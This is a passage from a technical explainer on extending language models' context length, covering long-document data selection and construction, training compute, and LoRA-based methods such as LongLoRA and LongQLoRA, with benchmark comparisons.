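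Most of the improvement was in retrieval. HELMET recall at 128K rose from 62.8 to 83.5, while scores for questions about long documents changed by at most 1.1 points at any length. On RULER, selecting documents did not consistently help with counting words or following chains of variables. This fits the selection method, which favours documents where a distant passage makes one particular token easy to predict.

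Selected documents also outperformed random ones in larger models. At a context length of 256K, with 34% long text, selection raised the average RULER score of Qwen3-8B from 85.6 to 87.1 and that of Olmo 3 7B from 65.7 to 73.0. After fine-tuning, the gains on two other long-context benchmarks were 0.6 to 1.7 points.

The Olmo developers had tried LongPPL and found no improvement over gzip, possibly because their filter was too lenient. They removed the fifth of documents with the fewest key tokens, or the top and bottom fifths together. Jia and colleagues tested the second rule and also found that it differed little from gzip and that both performed worse than random selection. Their own rule is far stricter. When they scored the full 128K tokens, only 52,000 of the three million documents, or 1.7%, passed the 5% threshold. At 128K tokens each, these would supply about seven billion tokens,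 barely more than one training run used, so strict selection needs a very large initial pool.

Key tokens also don't capture everything that makes a document useful. Paul and colleagues used a similar measure and found that key tokens make up 0.87% of the text in books and 1.82% in code repositories, but books gave a better average than code repositories in Gao and colleagues' tests. Following a plot may require many small inferences from earlier chapters, none of which makes a single word much easier to predict.

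### Creating long-distance connections

Developers can also add connections within documents they already have. The Olmo team did this with PDFs of 32K to 64K tokens. Its program divides each document into two to eight sections and picks the nouns and noun phrases in each section that score highest on a statistic favouring words common there but rare elsewhere. For each phrase, it collects eight passages that contain it. An existing 32-billion-weight model, OLMo 2 Instruct, writes exercises from this material, and the program inserts them at random points in the document.

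One kind of exercise is to count how often each of five common words occurs in a section of a long document. The other presents the information about a phrase in one of twelve forms, such as a quiz, a debate or a dialogue between a professor and a student. OLMo 2 never has to process the whole document, so a model with a short context can produce training material for one with a long context.

Adding these exercises raised RULER scores compared with natural documents alone. But RULER also contains tasks about the most common words in a text, and the developers used it to guide their recipe, so some of the gain may come from practising tasks like those in the test. Artificial data can also do harm during fine-tuning. When Gao and colleagues added generated questions and summaries of long texts to ProLong's fine-tuning data, the long-context average fell from 55.7 to 54.1 with 1% artificial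 data and to 43.3 with 50%.

#### Combining short documents

A developer without long documents can join related short ones. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* lists several ways to find them, including grouping texts by meaning or by the search queries they would answer. The method in *NExtLong* (2025) splits a document into pieces and puts similar but irrelevant texts between them, so that connected passages end up far apart. Training Llama 3 8B on about four billion tokens of this data produced better recall and ranking than training it on texts grouped by search query.

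Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyLong*, check that the texts they combine are actually useful to the model in training:

1. The model reads a short document and marks the positions where it is most uncertain about the next token.
2. A search program uses the text around each position to find other documents that might help.
3. The model rereads the original with each candidate placed in front of it. The program keeps a candidate only if it clearly reduces the uncertainty at the marked position.
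4. A second search finds texts that resemble the helpful ones, to serve as distractors.
5. The program shuffles helpful texts and distractors and places them before the original document until the sequence is full.

After training on a billion tokens, the updated model repeats the procedure, because positions that were difficult at the start may have become easy. Four rounds raised Qwen2.5-3B's average RULER score to 76.6. EntropyLong, an earlier method that checks the texts once and uses no distractors, reached 75.0. The distractors contributed more than the repetition, and replacing them with random text lowered the score by almost three points.

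The researchers also trained Olmo 3 7B on 50 billion tokens, using either their own PolicyLong sequences or Olmo's official extension data. On RULER at 128K, the model trained on PolicyLong scored 72.7 and the one trained on the official data scored 65.4. Part of this lead comes from testing at 128K, since the official mix has no PDFs above 64K. At 64K the scores were 73.3 and 71.4.

Natural long documents still appear to be the better choice for developers who have them. Jia and colleagues' document-selection study used the same base model and RULER lengths as PolicyLong. Training on four billion tokens, the same number as PolicyLong, of natural documents that had passed only the gzip filter gave a score of 77.6. Other training settings may have differed, so the one-point difference from PolicyLong is imprecise, but it does suggest that elaborate construction is mainly useful where long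 text is unavailable.

#### Following code across repositories

OctoLong builds long documents by combining code files with the definitions of the functions they call, which are often in other repositories. These connections are explicit in the code, so the method can follow them without using a model to infer them. Paul and colleagues selected 92,000 files from 12,000 well-maintained Python repositories. For each file, their program finds the definition of every function and class the code uses and places it in front of the file. It then does the same for the definitions it has just added, for up to ten rounds or until the document reaches 128K tokens. The finished document begins with the most distant dependencies and ends with the original file.

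This produced 6.2 billion tokens. In samples without the 128K limit, about 7% of the tokens were key tokens, roughly four times the share in ordinary repositories. With ten rounds, the median length was 201,000 tokens, so the method can supply documents for much longer contexts.

Paul and colleagues put these tokens into a 50-billion-token mix and used it to extend Qwen3 models from 32K to 128K. Compared with a version trained on a copy of the ProLong mix, the 8B model scored about three points higher on three tests of long code and four points higher on a test of recalling earlier parts of a conversation. The researchers credit the cross-repository code, which makes up 12% of the mix. But the rest of the mix also differed. Books, for example, fell from 30% to 10%, while scientific papers and other PDFs rose from 4% to 19%. The new code may well have helped, but its effect can't be separated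 from that of the other changes.

### Costs outside the token budget

Much of the work on long documents happens before training and isn't counted in the token budget. The Olmo developers, for example, extracted text from PDFs with a program called olmOCR. If the extraction model has seven billion weights, generating the pool's roughly 605 billion natural tokens takes at least 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, at two FLOPs per weight per token. Training a 7B model on 50 billion tokens takes 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs, plus attention. Extraction could therefore take several times as much compute as the extension itself. However, the developers also used the PDFs in pretraining, and anyone who downloads the finished text can skip the extraction.

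Scoring documents to select training data can take more compute than the training itself. Jia and colleagues estimate that scoring all three million documents over 128K tokens takes between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours on H20 chips. The six-billion-token run that followed needs about 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs by the training formula, or roughly 2,000 GPU-hours on the same chips at 40% of peak speed. Reading only the first half of each 128K span reduced the time per document from 16.6 to 7.3 seconds with almost no loss in the quality of the selection. Scoring still takes more compute than one training run of this size, so it makes most sense for developers who will use the selected documents repeatedly or to train a larger model.

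Building documents takes computation and setup beyond the training itself. Olmo's exercises required a 32-billion-weight model to write material for almost 700,000 documents. OctoLong needs a working software environment for every file it starts from. PolicyLong describes the overhead of repeating its checks as close to zero, because the searches run on CPUs while the GPUs train. This refers to waiting time, since the model still has to read the candidates, and the first round of checks has to finish before training can start.

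The last step is packing the documents into sequences of equal length. The simplest method joins everything end to end and cuts at fixed intervals, which splits many long documents and prevents the model from learning connections between the separated parts. Best-fit packing starts with the longest documents and puts each into the sequence where it leaves the least space. The Olmo developers found that this substantially improved long-context scores with very little padding, and Paul and colleagues used it to fill more than 99.8% of the available space.

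The order of the packed sequences determines how much time a document mask saves. Gao and colleagues found that the mask alone made training on eight H100s only 0.4% faster, because some GPUs had to wait for others. When they arranged the batches so that all GPUs had similar amounts of attention to compute at the same time, the gain rose to 11.7%. This gain shrinks with more GPUs, because each processes fewer batches per update, which leaves less to rearrange. The mask also raised the average long-context score from 53.6 to 54.6.

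## How adapters extend context and what they save

Adapters save memory and compute by updating fewer weights. They cut memory a great deal but compute only moderately, because every training token still has to pass through the whole model. The compute saving also shrinks as sequences get longer, so LongLoRA and several of its successors combine an adapter with a way to reduce the compute used by attention. Using an adapter doesn't reduce the need for long documents.

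### The LoRA update

LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, where r is the adapter's rank. Training changes only A and B, which together have (m + n) × r weights, compared with m × n in W. In Llama 2 7B, the matrix that produces the queries has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, A and B together have 65,536 weights, 1/256 as many.

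A reduces each token's vector from 4,096 numbers to eight, and B expands the eight back to 4,096. The adapter can therefore change the matrix's output in only eight independent directions. LoRA is based on the assumption that a few directions are enough to adapt a trained model. B usually starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original.

After training, a developer can add BA to W and discard the adapter, so the finished model takes no more compute or memory to run than the original. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) contrasts this with methods that learn extra vectors and place them before the prompt, which lengthens the context. The survey also repeats an early measurement in which LoRA cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The frozen weights alone occupy 350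 GB at two bytes each.

### Compute per token

Freezing the weights removes the 2N FLOPs for their gradients from the 6N that full-parameter training takes per token. The adapter's own weights, N_A of them, take the usual six FLOPs each, and the attention term stays the same. The total per token is

4N + 6N_A + 6 × L × d × s.

In the 8B example, a rank-16 adapter on every matrix has 42 million weights. Its term adds less than 1%, so the table leaves it out.

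| Sequence length | Full-parameter (billion FLOPs per token) | LoRA (billion FLOPs per token) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 54.4 | 38.4 | 29% |
| 64K | 99.5 | 83.5 | 16% |
| 128K | 151.1 | 135.1 | 11% |
| 512K | 460.3 | 444.3 | 3% |

LoRA saves the same 16 billion FLOPs per token at every context length, but attention takes more compute as the context grows, so the saving becomes a smaller share of the total. Activation checkpointing reduces that share further because training has to repeat the forward pass with or without LoRA. With checkpointing, LoRA saves about 22% of the compute at 8K tokens and 12% at 64K.

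Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to 2025 research by Thinking Machines Lab, states that well-configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute. That figure is the ratio of 4N to 6N, the approximate FLOPs per token for LoRA and full fine-tuning of a model with N parameters. These counts omit attention, so the figure fits training on short sequences, where attention takes little compute. It also depends on LoRA needing no more tokens than full fine-tuning.

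The second assumption doesn't always hold. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B to find the next step in logical proofs that became harder as training went on. They counted LoRA's compute as 4N + 6N_A per token, without an attention term. A rank-8 adapter reached the final level with 0.95 times the compute of full-parameter training but 1.56 times as many steps. At rank 64, the ratios were 0.85 and 1.13. But the rank-8 adapter took almost twice the compute of full-parameter training to complete the first quarter of the difficulty range.

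Huang and colleagues ran each setting once, on a small model and a task unrelated to context extension. Their compute figures also come from the formula, so they aren't an independent test of it. The experiment still shows how extra steps can use up most of the saving per token. In the 8B example, LoRA can train on 42% more tokens at 8K before it uses more compute than full-parameter training, but only 12% more at 128K.

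### How LongLoRA works

LongLoRA reduces attention computation as well as the number of trainable weights. Chen, Qian and colleagues used it to extend the context of Llama 2 7B from 4,096 to 100,000 tokens on a single machine with eight A100s, and that of the 70B model to 32,768.

The method first applies position interpolation. During training, it splits each sequence into four groups of equal length, and tokens attend only within their group. In a sequence of 8,192 tokens, the groups cover tokens 1 to 2,048, 2,049 to 4,096 and so on. These groups alone would keep information from passing between the four parts of the text, so half of the attention heads use groups shifted by 1,024 tokens. Token 2,049, for example, comes first in its unshifted group and can't attend to any earlier tokens there. In the shifted heads, it belongs to the group from 1,025 to 3,072 and can attend to the 1,024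 tokens before it. Information can then travel further along the text with each layer.

Chen and colleagues tested this shifted sparse attention separately from LoRA, by training all the weights of Llama 2 7B and measuring perplexity on books. The tests used full attention as the baseline:

| Attention during training | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 8.02 | 8.05 | 8.04 |
| Groups, no shift | 8.29 | 8.83 | 9.47 |
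| Groups, half the heads shifted | 8.04 | 8.03 | 8.08 |

The shift removes nearly all of the increase in perplexity without adding any compute. Smaller groups work less well; at 8K, reducing the group size from a quarter of the sequence to an eighth raised perplexity from 8.04 to 8.16. These results don't establish that the model learns to use distant text equally well, because average perplexity depends little on distant text.

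After training, the model returns to full attention, which improves quality and keeps it compatible with existing software. A LongLoRA model trained for 32K had a perplexity of 8.64 when tested with grouped attention and 8.12 with full attention. Models trained with other sparse patterns did worse after the switch. One trained with dilated attention, which skips tokens at regular intervals, scored 8.75 when tested with the same pattern but 11.78 with full attention. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely each pattern resembles the attention used in pretraining, since a group of consecutive tokens looks much like an ordinary short text.

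Shifted sparse attention divides the attention term of the compute formula by four. In the 8B example at 128K, this lowers LoRA's compute per token from 135 billion FLOPs to 58 billion, compared with 151 billion for ordinary full-parameter training. Full-parameter training can also use sparse attention, and with the same groups it would take 74 billion. A developer with enough memory can therefore get most of the reduction while updating every weight.

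### Why plain LoRA failed at 32K

LongLoRA also changes which weights are trained. Chen and colleagues first used LoRA adapters on the four attention matrices of each layer (queries, keys, values and output) and froze everything else. They then also trained the embeddings, the table that turns each input token into a vector, and the normalization layers, which rescale vectors between the steps of a layer. All the runs below extended Llama 2 7B to a 32K context with shifted sparse attention.

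| Trainable weights | Perplexity at 32K |
|---|---|
| All | 8.08 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 11.44 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 11.82 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 11.96 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 11.98 |
| LoRA, rank 8, and normalization | 10.49 |
| LoRA, rank 8, and embeddings | 8.29 |
| LoRA, rank 8, and both | 8.12 |

Training the embeddings and normalization layers as well brings the adapter within 0.04 perplexity of full-parameter training. Most of the improvement comes from the embeddings. The embedding table has 131 million weights, just under 2% of the model, compared with 8.4 million in the rank-8 matrices and 0.27 million in the normalization layers. Despite LongLoRA's name, most of the weights it trains are therefore not low-rank. Training the embeddings takes extra memory for their gradients and optimizer state but almost no extra compute.

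The rank-256 adapter did slightly worse than the rank-8 adapter, even though it can represent every change the smaller one can, so a lack of capacity can't explain the result. The training settings are a more likely cause. Chen and colleagues list the same learning rate, 0.00002, for their 7B models whether they trained all the weights or an adapter. Common LoRA software also multiplies BA by a constant divided by the rank, so raising the rank without raising the constant weakens the update. The table shows that training the embeddings fixes the problem under these settings, but it leaves open whether plain LoRA could extend context under others.

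Extending the 7B model to 32K with LongLoRA gave slightly worse results than training all its weights with the same sparse attention, and the gap was larger on short text. On a second set of books, the LongLoRA version had a perplexity of 7.22 at 32K tokens, compared with 7.03 for the fully trained version. At 2,048 tokens, the scores were 8.29 and 7.76. For the 13B model, both versions scored 7.14 at 2,048 tokens, and the LongLoRA version was slightly ahead at 32K.

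### Hours and memory on eight A100s

Chen and colleagues also timed LoRA and LongLoRA in the 1,000-step test described earlier for full-parameter training. Each cell gives the training time and the peak memory per GPU.

| Method | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter | 7.4 h, 46.3 GB | 16.3 h, 57.4 GB | 39.8 h, 68.8 GB | Out of memory |
| LoRA | 6.0 h, 25.7 GB | 14.0 h, 34.7 GB | 36.5 h, 46.5 GB | 92.5 h, 71.1 GB |
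| LongLoRA | 5.2 h, 25.6 GB | 11.3 h, 34.6 GB | 24.6 h, 46.4 GB | 52.4 h, 69.8 GB |

At 32K, LongLoRA took 15.2 hours less than full-parameter training. LoRA saved 3.3 of those hours and sparse attention saved 11.9. LoRA also saved 22.3 GB of memory per GPU, but sparse attention saved only 0.1 GB because FlashAttention already avoids storing the attention scores. Sparse attention had a larger advantage before most developers adopted FlashAttention. Without FlashAttention, it lowered memory at 8K from 55.5 to 30.3 GB and training time from 17.5 to 8.2 hours.

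LoRA saves between 20 and 23 GB of memory at all three lengths where a comparison is possible, which was enough to double the longest sequence that fits on this machine, from 32K to 64K. The time saving shrinks from 19% at 8K to 14% at 16K and 8% at 32K. With checkpointing, which these runs used, the compute formula predicts 22%, 19% and 15%. The measured saving probably falls faster because attention uses the GPUs less efficiently than the large matrix multiplications, so its share of the time is larger than its share of the FLOPs. At 32K, the formula predicts that LongLoRA needs 65% of LoRA's compute, which is close to the measured 67% of LoRA's time.

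The 32K runs took 318 A100 GPU-hours with all weights trained and 197 with LongLoRA. Both processed the same 64,000 sequences of 32,768 tokens, or 2.1 billion tokens. Fu, Panda and colleagues trained all the weights of the same model on five billion tokens to reach good retrieval at 128K. LongLoRA uses fewer GPU-hours per token, but the number of tokens is of the same order as in leaner continued pretraining. Chen and colleagues found that full-parameter training improved faster at first, but the gap narrowed after about 200 steps. An adapter run that stops very early may therefore lose more quality than the final figures suggest.

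### SinkLoRA and the problem with shifting

LongLoRA forms the shifted groups by moving the first half-group of tokens to the end of the sequence, where it follows the last half-group and shares a group with it. In an 8K sequence, tokens 1 to 1,024 can then attend to tokens 7,169 to 8,192, which come later in the document.

Zhang (2024), in *SinkLoRA*, argues that this leak and the mixing of groups make shifted attention much worse than full attention. Zhang proposes moving the shifted heads back to ordinary groups and letting every token, whatever its group, attend to the first four tokens of the text, which serve as attention sinks.

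Zhang fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on long instructions and measured perplexity with 8,192 tokens. For Llama 2, perplexity was 7.83 with full attention, 8.60 with shifted attention and 7.85 with the sink version. For Llama 3, it was 4.65, 5.13 and 4.66. In an ablation on Llama 2, perplexity fell from 9.09 to 8.91 with global tokens alone, to 8.86 with only the shift undone, and to 8.64 with both changes.

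This evidence is weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues found a perplexity difference of only 0.02 between shifted and full attention at the same length, compared with 0.77 here. When they prevented the leak by putting the moved tokens in their own group, perplexity barely changed, from 8.04 to 8.03. Zhang's training data differed, which may explain part of the disagreement. But Zhang's paper also gives almost identical Llama 2 scores for two different test sets, one of books and one of mathematical documents, so at least one label must be wrong. The paper also describes the four sink tokens as attending to the whole sequence. Unless the causal mask blocks this, they could pass later text back to every token, a larger leak than the one they replace.

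### LongQLoRA on one 32 GB GPU

*LongQLoRA* (Yang, 2023) combined position interpolation and shifted sparse attention with 4-bit QLoRA. It extended the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 to 8,192 tokens, and even to 12K, on one V100. The 7B run took 1,000 steps with 16 sequences each. At 8,192 tokens per sequence, that is 131 million tokens, a quarter of what LongLoRA used for the same length.

Yang applied rank-64 adapters to all seven weight matrices in each layer, including those of the feed-forward block, and did not train the embeddings or normalization layers. The formula (m + n) × r gives about 160 million trainable weights, so the paper's figure of 1.5 million appears to be a mistake. LongQLoRA therefore trains slightly more weights than LongLoRA, even counting LongLoRA's embeddings, and its lower memory use comes mainly from the four-bit storage.

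| Model, tested in 4-bit form | Perplexity on books at 8K |
|---|---|
| LongLoRA, adapter | 8.20 |
| MPT-7B-8K | 7.98 |
| LongQLoRA | 7.96 |
| LongLoRA's sparse attention, all weights trained | 7.93 |

Yang credits the larger rank and the additional adapters for the result. The rank seems to matter little, since an otherwise identical rank-8 adapter reached a perplexity of 8.01, still well below LongLoRA's 8.20. The additional adapters may matter more, and so may the learning rate, which was ten times what Chen and colleagues used. Either way, some adapters can extend context without trained embeddings. This is less certain at 32K, because Yang only doubled the context, which rescaling alone handles fairly well. Perplexity was 9.45 before any training and 8.14 after 100 steps, or 13 million tokens.

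MPT-7B-8K is an earlier 7B model trained on another 500 billion tokens at a context length of 8K. That is almost 4,000 times as many tokens as LongQLoRA used, yet the two models have nearly the same perplexity. The extra tokens surely taught MPT other things that perplexity doesn't capture. On 4,096 tokens of text, MPT scored 7.82, the original Llama 2 7.86 and LongQLoRA 8.07, so the adapter made Llama 2 slightly worse at its original context length. Training all the weights with LongLoRA's sparse attention raised perplexity less, to 7.93.

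### Llama 3 from 8K to 80K in eight hours

A later project, *Extending Llama-3's Context Ten-Fold Overnight* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2024), reduced the training data rather than the attention. It extended Llama 3 8B Instruct, a version already trained to follow instructions, mainly by training it to answer questions about long documents instead of continuing to predict raw text.

OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the material for 3,500 long examples, each with a context of 64K to 80K tokens. Some questions ask for one detail in a book or paper, and GPT-4 wrote these from a segment of under 4,096 tokens rather than the whole text. Others require combining information from several places or comparing separate texts on similar subjects. The rest ask for a biography of a main character in a book. The researchers grouped all the questions about one text into a single conversation, so the model processed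 each long text once for many answers.

The researchers added 5,000 samples of ordinary text, to limit forgetting, and the 12,000 instruction examples from the LongLoRA project, which have up to 16K tokens. The long examples total between 0.23 and 0.29 billion tokens, roughly an eighth of the number LongLoRA used to reach a 32K context. They trained a rank-32 adapter on the four attention matrices and, as in LongLoRA, also trained the embeddings. They raised the RoPE base from 500,000 to 200 million. One pass through the data took eight hours on eight A800s, or 64 GPU-hours.

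| Test | Original (8K context) | Extended model |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench, average of six task types | 43.2 | 47.2 |
| LongBench, code completion | 53.2 | 52.0 |
| Questions about whole books | 7.0 | 30.9 |
| Summaries of whole books | 16.4 | 14.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 65.9 | 64.4 |

LongBench is a collection of realistic tasks, most of them shorter than 32K. The extended model also found every planted fact in the needle test up to 80K and did well between 80K and 128K, lengths it had never trained on. Zhang and colleagues see the result as evidence that language models have a large unused capacity for longer contexts, much as Fu and colleagues had argued for full-parameter training.

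The gain on books is harder to interpret. The extended model beat GPT-4, which scored 22.2 on the same questions. GPT-4 was the stronger model in general, so training on this kind of question probably helped. The original model could process only 8K tokens of each book, so its score is a poor baseline for judging the extension. The summary scores are also doubtful, because they measure word overlap with a reference, and the original model with its 8K context beat GPT-4 with 128K. The experiment shows that a developer can teach a model a useful set of long-document tasks with very little training, provided that a stronger model is available to write the examples. The 64 GPU-hours don't include the computation GPT-4 used to write them.

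### Work since 2025

Few recent projects follow LongLoRA directly. *HiCI* (2026) addresses LongLoRA's main weakness, which is that tokens in distant groups can't exchange information directly during training. It builds summaries of each group, combines them into a summary of the whole text, and lets attention within the groups draw on both kinds of summary.

*EndPrompt* (2026) avoids training on long sequences. Like PoSE, it creates long distances by changing position numbers, but it keeps the original short text in one piece and adds only a brief closing prompt with positions near the target length. For LLaMA models extended from 8K to 64K, it reports average RULER scores of 76.0 for its own method, 73.0 for LongLoRA and 69.2 for full-length training. The last result is surprising because the other two methods approximate full-length training. The settings of that baseline may be part of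 the reason.

Other work has moved from extending short-context models to training models that already have a long context, as the BMW and LongStraw experiments did with QLoRA. There are also methods that extend context without training. *Jet-Long* (2026) describes extension without fine-tuning as the dominant way to deploy open-weight models at longer lengths. Its method keeps the original rotations for nearby tokens and rescales those for distant tokens by a factor that depends on the current length of the text. A developer who needs only a moderate increase may therefore be able to use such a method instead of training an adapter.

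### Storing a document in an adapter

Some adapters let a model answer questions about a long text without extending the model's context. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, with 309 million weights, to read a document and produce a LoRA adapter containing the document's information. The language model then uses the adapter to answer questions without the document in its context. Each document needs its own adapter, whereas an adapter for context extension is trained once and works with any text.

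The system runs the document through the frozen model in chunks of up to 8K tokens. A second network turns the resulting vectors into a rank-8 adapter for each chunk and joins the adapters, so a document of four chunks gets an adapter of rank 32. In training, this network learns to make the adapted model's answers match those the original model gives with the document in its context.

Charakorn and colleagues first tried the idea on a needle test with Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with a context length of 8K tokens. They trained the network only on texts of 32 to 256 tokens, but it still stored a four-digit number almost perfectly from texts of up to about 40K tokens, five times the language model's context length. For a 128K-token text, the model needed more than 12 GB of additional memory to answer with the text in its context, compared with less than 50 MB with the adapter. But accuracy had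 declined by that length.

Real documents, the longest about 32K tokens, were harder to store in an adapter. The researchers compared the adapted model with the same model given as much of the document as would fit in its context. The adapted model reached 86% of the score obtained with the text in context on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, 53% on questions about scientific papers, and 48% on a mixed set of documents. Producing an adapter took about 0.2 seconds, while training one separately for each document with 25 generated questions took around seven minutes.

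The speed depends on extensive training beforehand. The main network trained for 100,000 steps on more than 200,000 document tokens per step, or over 20 billion tokens counting repeats. Several of the continued-pretraining runs described earlier used fewer tokens, although they trained larger models.

Stored documents can also interfere with the model's existing knowledge. When the researchers stored only the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and asked unrelated factual questions, the model scored 0.096, compared with 0.201 when the same sentence was in its context. They suggest that the network had learned to treat every question as being about the stored text, because all of its training questions were.

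## How well adapter-extended models use long context

In the most direct comparison of extension methods, Lu and colleagues extended Llama 2 7B from 4K to 32K tokens in several ways. At 32K, the LongLoRA version scored 3.5 out of 100 on RULER, while the best version with all weights trained at that length scored 59.4. But the LongLoRA version also failed at lengths the original model handled easily, so its training probably went wrong. Researchers have since extended Llama 3 8B to 64K with ordinary LoRA and reached respectable scores, though without a full-parameter run to compare them with.

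### One recipe for every method

Lu and colleagues started every run from the same copy of Llama 2 7B and kept the training as similar as they could. Each trained model saw one billion tokens of SlimPajama with extra long documents, in batches of 32 sequences, at a learning rate of 0.00002. The perplexity and RULER scores in the table are for 32K tokens, and higher is better for every measure except perplexity.

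| Method | Weights trained | Perplexity on books | Needle test | LongBench | Learning from examples | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK scaling | All | 5.8 | 83.7 | 35.3 | 71.0 | 59.4 |
| NTK scaling, trained at 64K | All | 5.9 | 69.1 | 34.3 | 73.0 | 60.0 |
| Position interpolation | All | 5.9 | 42.1 | 33.5 | 75.5 | 57.7 |
| CLEX | All | 5.8 | 71.1 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 52.2 |
| YaRN | All | 5.9 | 46.7 | 33.5 | 75.0 | 37.0 |
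| Landmark attention | All | 8.1 | 50.9 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 13.6 |
| LongLoRA | Adapter, embeddings, normalization | 9.9 | 20.3 | 23.3 | 55.5 | 3.5 |
| Self-Extend | None | 6.1 | 25.8 | 33.6 | 72.0 | 29.5 |
| LM-Infinite | None | 6.7 | 23.9 | 25.8 | 61.5 | 12.3 |
| NTK scaling | None | 14.5 | 18.8 | 25.5 | 64.5 | 0.7 |

CLEX learns how to rescale positions for each context length. Landmark attention trains special tokens that stand for blocks of text and uses them to select which blocks to attend to. Self-Extend gives groups of distant tokens the same position number, so that all distances stay within the range used in training. LM-Infinite limits each token's attention to nearby text and the first few tokens.

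LongLoRA came last on LongBench and second to last on every other measure. On RULER it did worse than Self-Extend and LM-Infinite, which involve no training. The needle scores are low even for some good models, apparently because they average over lengths up to 64K tokens. Position interpolation, for example, retrieved facts well up to 32K but failed beyond that. LongBench separates the methods less clearly because its inputs average about 7,400 tokens. The original Llama 2 scored 32.9 on it when given at most 4K tokens of each input.

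### Signs of a failed training run

The strongest reason to doubt the LongLoRA result is its score on short inputs, because a model that had only failed to learn long-range retrieval should still find a number in a short text. At 4K tokens, where Llama 2 needs no extension, the original model scored 80.9 on RULER and the LongLoRA version scored 10.6. The LongLoRA version found almost nothing in any of the eight needle tasks, including the simplest, on which the original model was perfect. Position interpolation with all weights trained, which rescales positions in exactly the same way, scored 84.6.

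LongLoRA also had worse perplexity in Lu and colleagues' study, about 4 higher than position interpolation. In the LongLoRA paper, Chen and colleagues found a gap of only 0.19 on books between their 32K model and a version with all weights trained. When Lu and colleagues repeated the training with LongLoRA's own data and recipe, perplexity at 32K was 7.32, close to the 7.22 that Chen and colleagues had reported. Lu and colleagues' code therefore worked, and the failure came from something in the recipe they had used for all the methods. They published only perplexities for the retrained model, so its RULER score is unknown.

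It is unclear which part of the recipe was responsible. The learning rate was the same in both cases, and the number of updates was similar (about 950 compared with 1,000). The shared recipe used half as many sequences per update, different text, and a running average of the weights during training. This average could hurt an adapter more than a fully trained model because it includes weights from early steps, when LongLoRA improves more slowly. Lu and colleagues suspect that LongLoRA is sensitive to the training procedure, and they list the fixed settings as a limitation. They made one exception by searching for a better scaling factor for NTK, the method that performed best.

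A full-parameter run can fail in much the same way. Lu and colleagues repeated part of the study with Phi-2, a small Microsoft model with a context length of 2K. After full-parameter training with position interpolation, its RULER score at 2K fell from 83.7 to 25.5, and it scored 4.8 at 32K. With NTK scaling and the same training, it scored 81.2 at 2K and 32.1 at 32K. So a poor match between the model, the rescaling method and the training recipe can cause a collapse at short lengths.

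Even if the run had succeeded, the cause of any remaining gap would have been unclear, because LongLoRA both trains an adapter and uses shifted sparse attention during training. Lu and colleagues group it with methods that approximate attention and conclude that these methods trade accuracy for speed. But their experiment can't separate the effect of the sparse attention from that of the adapter, and LongLoRA returns to full attention after training anyway.

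Restricted attention during training isn't always harmful. In *When Precision Meets Position*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended Llama 2 7B and other models with a mask that blocks attention between unrelated documents but lets every token attend to one shared first token. These models beat those trained with full attention on RULER at lengths from 8K to 128K, and took less than half the time to train. Unlike this mask, however, LongLoRA's groups also cut connections within a document.

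### LongLoRA in other hands

Chen and colleagues tested retrieval with passkeys hidden in repeated filler sentences, with ten tries at each length. Their 7B model, extended to 32K with LongLoRA, kept its accuracy up to 33K or 34K tokens. When they stretched the positions further without more training, it still found 60% to 90% of the passkeys between 33K and 45K. On RULER's simplest needle task, which is very similar, Lu and colleagues' model scored zero at every length from 4K to 32K, though it was extended by nominally the same method.

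Finding a passkey is easy, though, and Chen and colleagues' harder tests compare models that differ in several ways. In one test, a model has to name a topic from early in a long conversation. Their 13B model was right 94% of the time at 16K, compared with 90% for LongChat-13B, which had all its weights trained. But LongChat had an older base model, from before Llama 2, and was trained on long conversations. A 7B version of LongLoRA scored 36.8 on LongBench, ahead of LongChat's 34.3, but only after further training on long questions and answers. These results show that an adapter-extended model can be useful, but not what full-parameter training would have achieved on the same data.

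In later slides, *LongLoRA and LongAlpaca for Long-context LLMs*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2024) present needle tests for Llama 3 8B at much longer contexts of 128K, 256K and 512K. They label the model "Llama3 8B + Shifted Sparse Attention" and don't mention LoRA there. The tests therefore support the attention pattern more than the adapter, though they are weak evidence for either.

*EndPrompt* offers a more useful comparison because it tests both LongLoRA and full-length training on RULER. Both runs extended Llama 3 8B from 8K to 64K with one billion tokens. The 64K scores below are derived from the published averages.

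| Length | LongLoRA | Full-length training |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 83.5 | 83.0 |
| 8K | 79.9 | 78.9 |
| 16K | 76.3 | 69.9 |
| 32K | 70.3 | 64.6 |
| 64K | 54.8 | 49.7 |

Here LongLoRA worked at every length tested and scored highest at each. Most of its lead came from tasks that require finding several facts at once, on which it scored about 20 points higher. Full-length training scored two or three points higher on question answering, and it also did better on two of the three tasks that require picking one fact from among many similar ones.

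I put little weight on the ranking of the two methods because the paper gives no settings for its baselines. In its LongBench table, full-length training also scores exactly two points more than LongLoRA in every category, with a third baseline exactly halfway between them, a pattern that is very unlikely in real measurements. The RULER scores don't show this pattern, and they at least contradict the idea that LongLoRA always fails.

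### Whether perplexity can settle the matter

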